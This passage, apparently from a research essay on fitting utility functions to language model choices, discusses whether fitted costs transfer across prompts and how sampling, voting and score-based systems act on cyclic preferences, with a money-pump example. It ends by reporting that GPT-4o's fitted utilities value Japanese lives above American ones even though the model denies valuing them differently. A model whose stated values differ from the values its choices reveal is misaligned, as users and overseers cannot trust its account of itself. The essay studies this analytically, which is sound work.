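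A fairer test is whether the costs predict what happens when the prompt changes. When Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, predicted and actual improvement had a correlation of 0.56. When the prompt instead gave the true probability of illness, the correlation was −0.26. Given this probability, the models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. The costs fitted to decisions made without a stated probability therefore didn't carry over to decisions made with one.

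*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in single decisions than in strategic games. A researcher who measured only the single decisions would overestimate how generous the models are in the games.

### Systems that sample, vote or act on fitted scores

Even if a utility function fails all these checks, a developer can build a system that follows it exactly. In the cyclic case of the three applicants, the model usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores rank C first, A second and B last. Three systems built on this model would behave differently:

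| Applicants offered | System that samples one answer | System that votes over 101 answers | System that picks the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, 70% of the time | A, almost always | A, always |
| B and C | B, 60% of the time | B, 98% of the time | C, always |
| C and A | C, 70% of the time | C, almost always | C, always |

The utilities only summarize the choices of the system that samples, because nothing in that system uses them. The system that votes follows the majority relation, so its choices form a cycle, and it needs a further rule to choose among all three applicants. The system that picks the higher score can't produce a cycle as long as its scores stay fixed. Its ordering comes from the scoring, and it ranks B and C in the opposite order from the model's usual recommendation.

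In the earlier money pump, this difference could affect how often a system pays to end up where it started. Suppose each system starts with A and is offered the same three swaps, to C, then B, then A, for a fee too small to affect its choices. The voting system will almost always make all three swaps and end up with A again. The sampling system will do so 29% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7). The scoring system will take C and then stop. Even in the ordered case, the sampling system would pay for all three swaps 8% of the time.

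Some real systems already use scores. Ford and colleagues describe LILO, which fits utilities to a language model's feedback and uses them to search for the best option, and LISTEN, which has one version that uses explicit utilities and another that runs tournaments of choices. A system that uses scores has a consistent ordering, but the ordering can depend on how the developer asked the questions. On six of Ford and colleagues' 48 pairs, a system that scored offers by the customer's maximum price would clearly disagree with one that used direct comparisons, when both use Claude Opus 4.8. Refitting the scores after new comparisons could change the ordering again.

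If a system selects options by their fitted utilities, it matters little whether the model would work harder for an outcome it prefers. For example, an aid agency that distributed money according to GPT-4o's fitted utilities would value Japanese lives far above American ones, even if GPT-4o denied valuing them differently.
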